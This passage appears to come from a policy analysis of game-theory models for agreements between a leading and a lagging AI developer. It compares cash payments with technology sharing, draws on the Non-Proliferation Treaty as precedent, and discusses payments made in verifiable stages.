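The requirement that the gap be neither too small nor too large applies only when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out even without a deal. If they are worth a lot, both sides gain too much from racing for a deal to be possible, whatever the gap. This may be a serious obstacle to a deal on AI, since companies already earn large sums from models that fall well short of a decisive breakthrough.

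### Why cash can fail where technology works

If the leader makes ongoing cash payments to the laggard to stop racing, the gap between them grows. Suppose a laggard that is five discoveries behind would give up even without payment. The leader will then stop paying once the gap reaches five. A laggard that is four behind expects this, so it starts racing again while it still has a chance. The leader expects that in turn and stops paying when the gap is three. The same reasoning applies to every smaller gap, so they never make the deal. If the leader instead makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and continue to race.

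Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, so the leader always has a reason to honor the agreement. The advantage is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is probably far off. When discoveries are rare, cash can work because the payments would continue for a long time, and in some cases only cash works.

Payments for specific tasks depend less on the threat of a race. In the 1990s the United States helped pay for Russia to bring nuclear warheads home from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, dismantle them and store the material securely. Both governments wanted this work done. The AI equivalent might be a rich country paying for the monitoring equipment in a poorer rival's data centres.

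Sharing can sometimes work even if one side cannot check on the other. A laggard that researches in secret has to pay for the research and risks an accident that would expose it, so cheating may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is far away. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can promise to share something on a fixed schedule. This arrangement is more fragile, because a leader that has a run of bad luck may have nothing to share and appear to be cheating.

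### Does sharing speed up the rival?

Sharing technology makes the deal stable but also dangerous, because a laggard that has received years of technology can break the agreement from a much stronger position than if it had stopped without help. In Gan's formula, if the rate of diffusion doubled, a laggard that depends on the leader's ideas would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. A leader that also plans to pause should therefore be more cautious about sharing than one that plans to keep going.

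*The IAEA Solution* takes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its main example. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to develop them, and states with more advanced technology promised to help them use nuclear energy peacefully. The first American and Soviet draft offered no such help, but the two governments added it after other countries, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to giving up nuclear weapons for nothing. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

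The treaty's record gives some support to both sides of the argument. Several studies cited in the paper find that countries that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons. One of them also finds that treaty members are less likely to start a weapons programme. Another scholar found that the prospect of assistance persuaded some countries to join, particularly after India's 1974 nuclear explosion led suppliers to make their help conditional on nonproliferation commitments. The effect of sharing may therefore depend on what the recipient has to promise. Security guarantees from allies also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so the treaty was not solely responsible.

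Nuclear suppliers can help a country generate electricity while withholding the designs for a bomb. AI is harder to divide this way, because a better general model is useful for almost everything, including further AI research. Safety methods, medical applications and supervised access to a finished model would probably help a rival less than chips or training techniques. They would also be less attractive as payment, since a laggard is likely to want most the technology that the leader is most afraid to share.

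### When the laggard pays the leader

The laggard can also compensate the leader. Under the equal cap in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader loses 0.26 and the laggard gains 0.40, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. The range is wider under Aarne and Petrie's treaty, where a leader with an 80% chance of winning would need 0.08 to join and the laggard could pay up to 0.73.

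These figures assume that money or other favours can make up for a lost lead. China might offer secure supplies of rare-earth minerals, better access to its market or concessions on another dispute. Each might appeal to the United States, but a government that considers AI leadership essential to its survival may refuse to trade it for anything.

Payments also raise a timing problem. If the laggard pays first, the leader can keep both the payment and its chips, but if the leader dismantles its chips first, the laggard has less reason to pay. They could instead proceed in small stages, with the laggard paying for each reduction once inspectors confirmed it. If one side then cheated, the other would lose only one stage's payment or reduction, provided that no single stage caused a decisive shift in power.
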